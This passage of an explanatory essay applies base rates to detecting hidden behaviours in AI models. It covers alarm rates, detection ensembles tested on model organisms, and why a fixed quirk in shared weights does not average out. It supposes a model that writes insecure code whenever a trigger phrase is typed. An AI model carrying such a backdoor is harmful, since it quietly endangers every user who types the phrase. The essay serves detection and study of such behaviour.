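Someone who dismissed the alarm because nearly all models are safe would be wrong about half the time. If the test raises no alarm, the probability that M has the behaviour falls to about one in 1,000. The share of models with the behaviour is a useful starting point in both calculations, but it doesn't replace examining M.

The detection rate of 90 per cent would come from an ensemble. Researchers usually measure such rates on model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known quirk. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how easily interpretability methods can read such a model depends strongly on how it was trained. A rate measured on models that acquired a quirk in one way may therefore be wrong for a model that acquired it in another.

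A small share is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a model's weights are quenched disorder rather than noise. Training fixes them once, and every copy of M has the same ones. If 1 per cent of models respond to the phrase with insecure code, then M does so either for everyone who types the phrase or for nobody, and running more copies of M does not average this risk away. If the risk were noise instead, each conversation would independently have a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, and about 10,000 in every million would do so.
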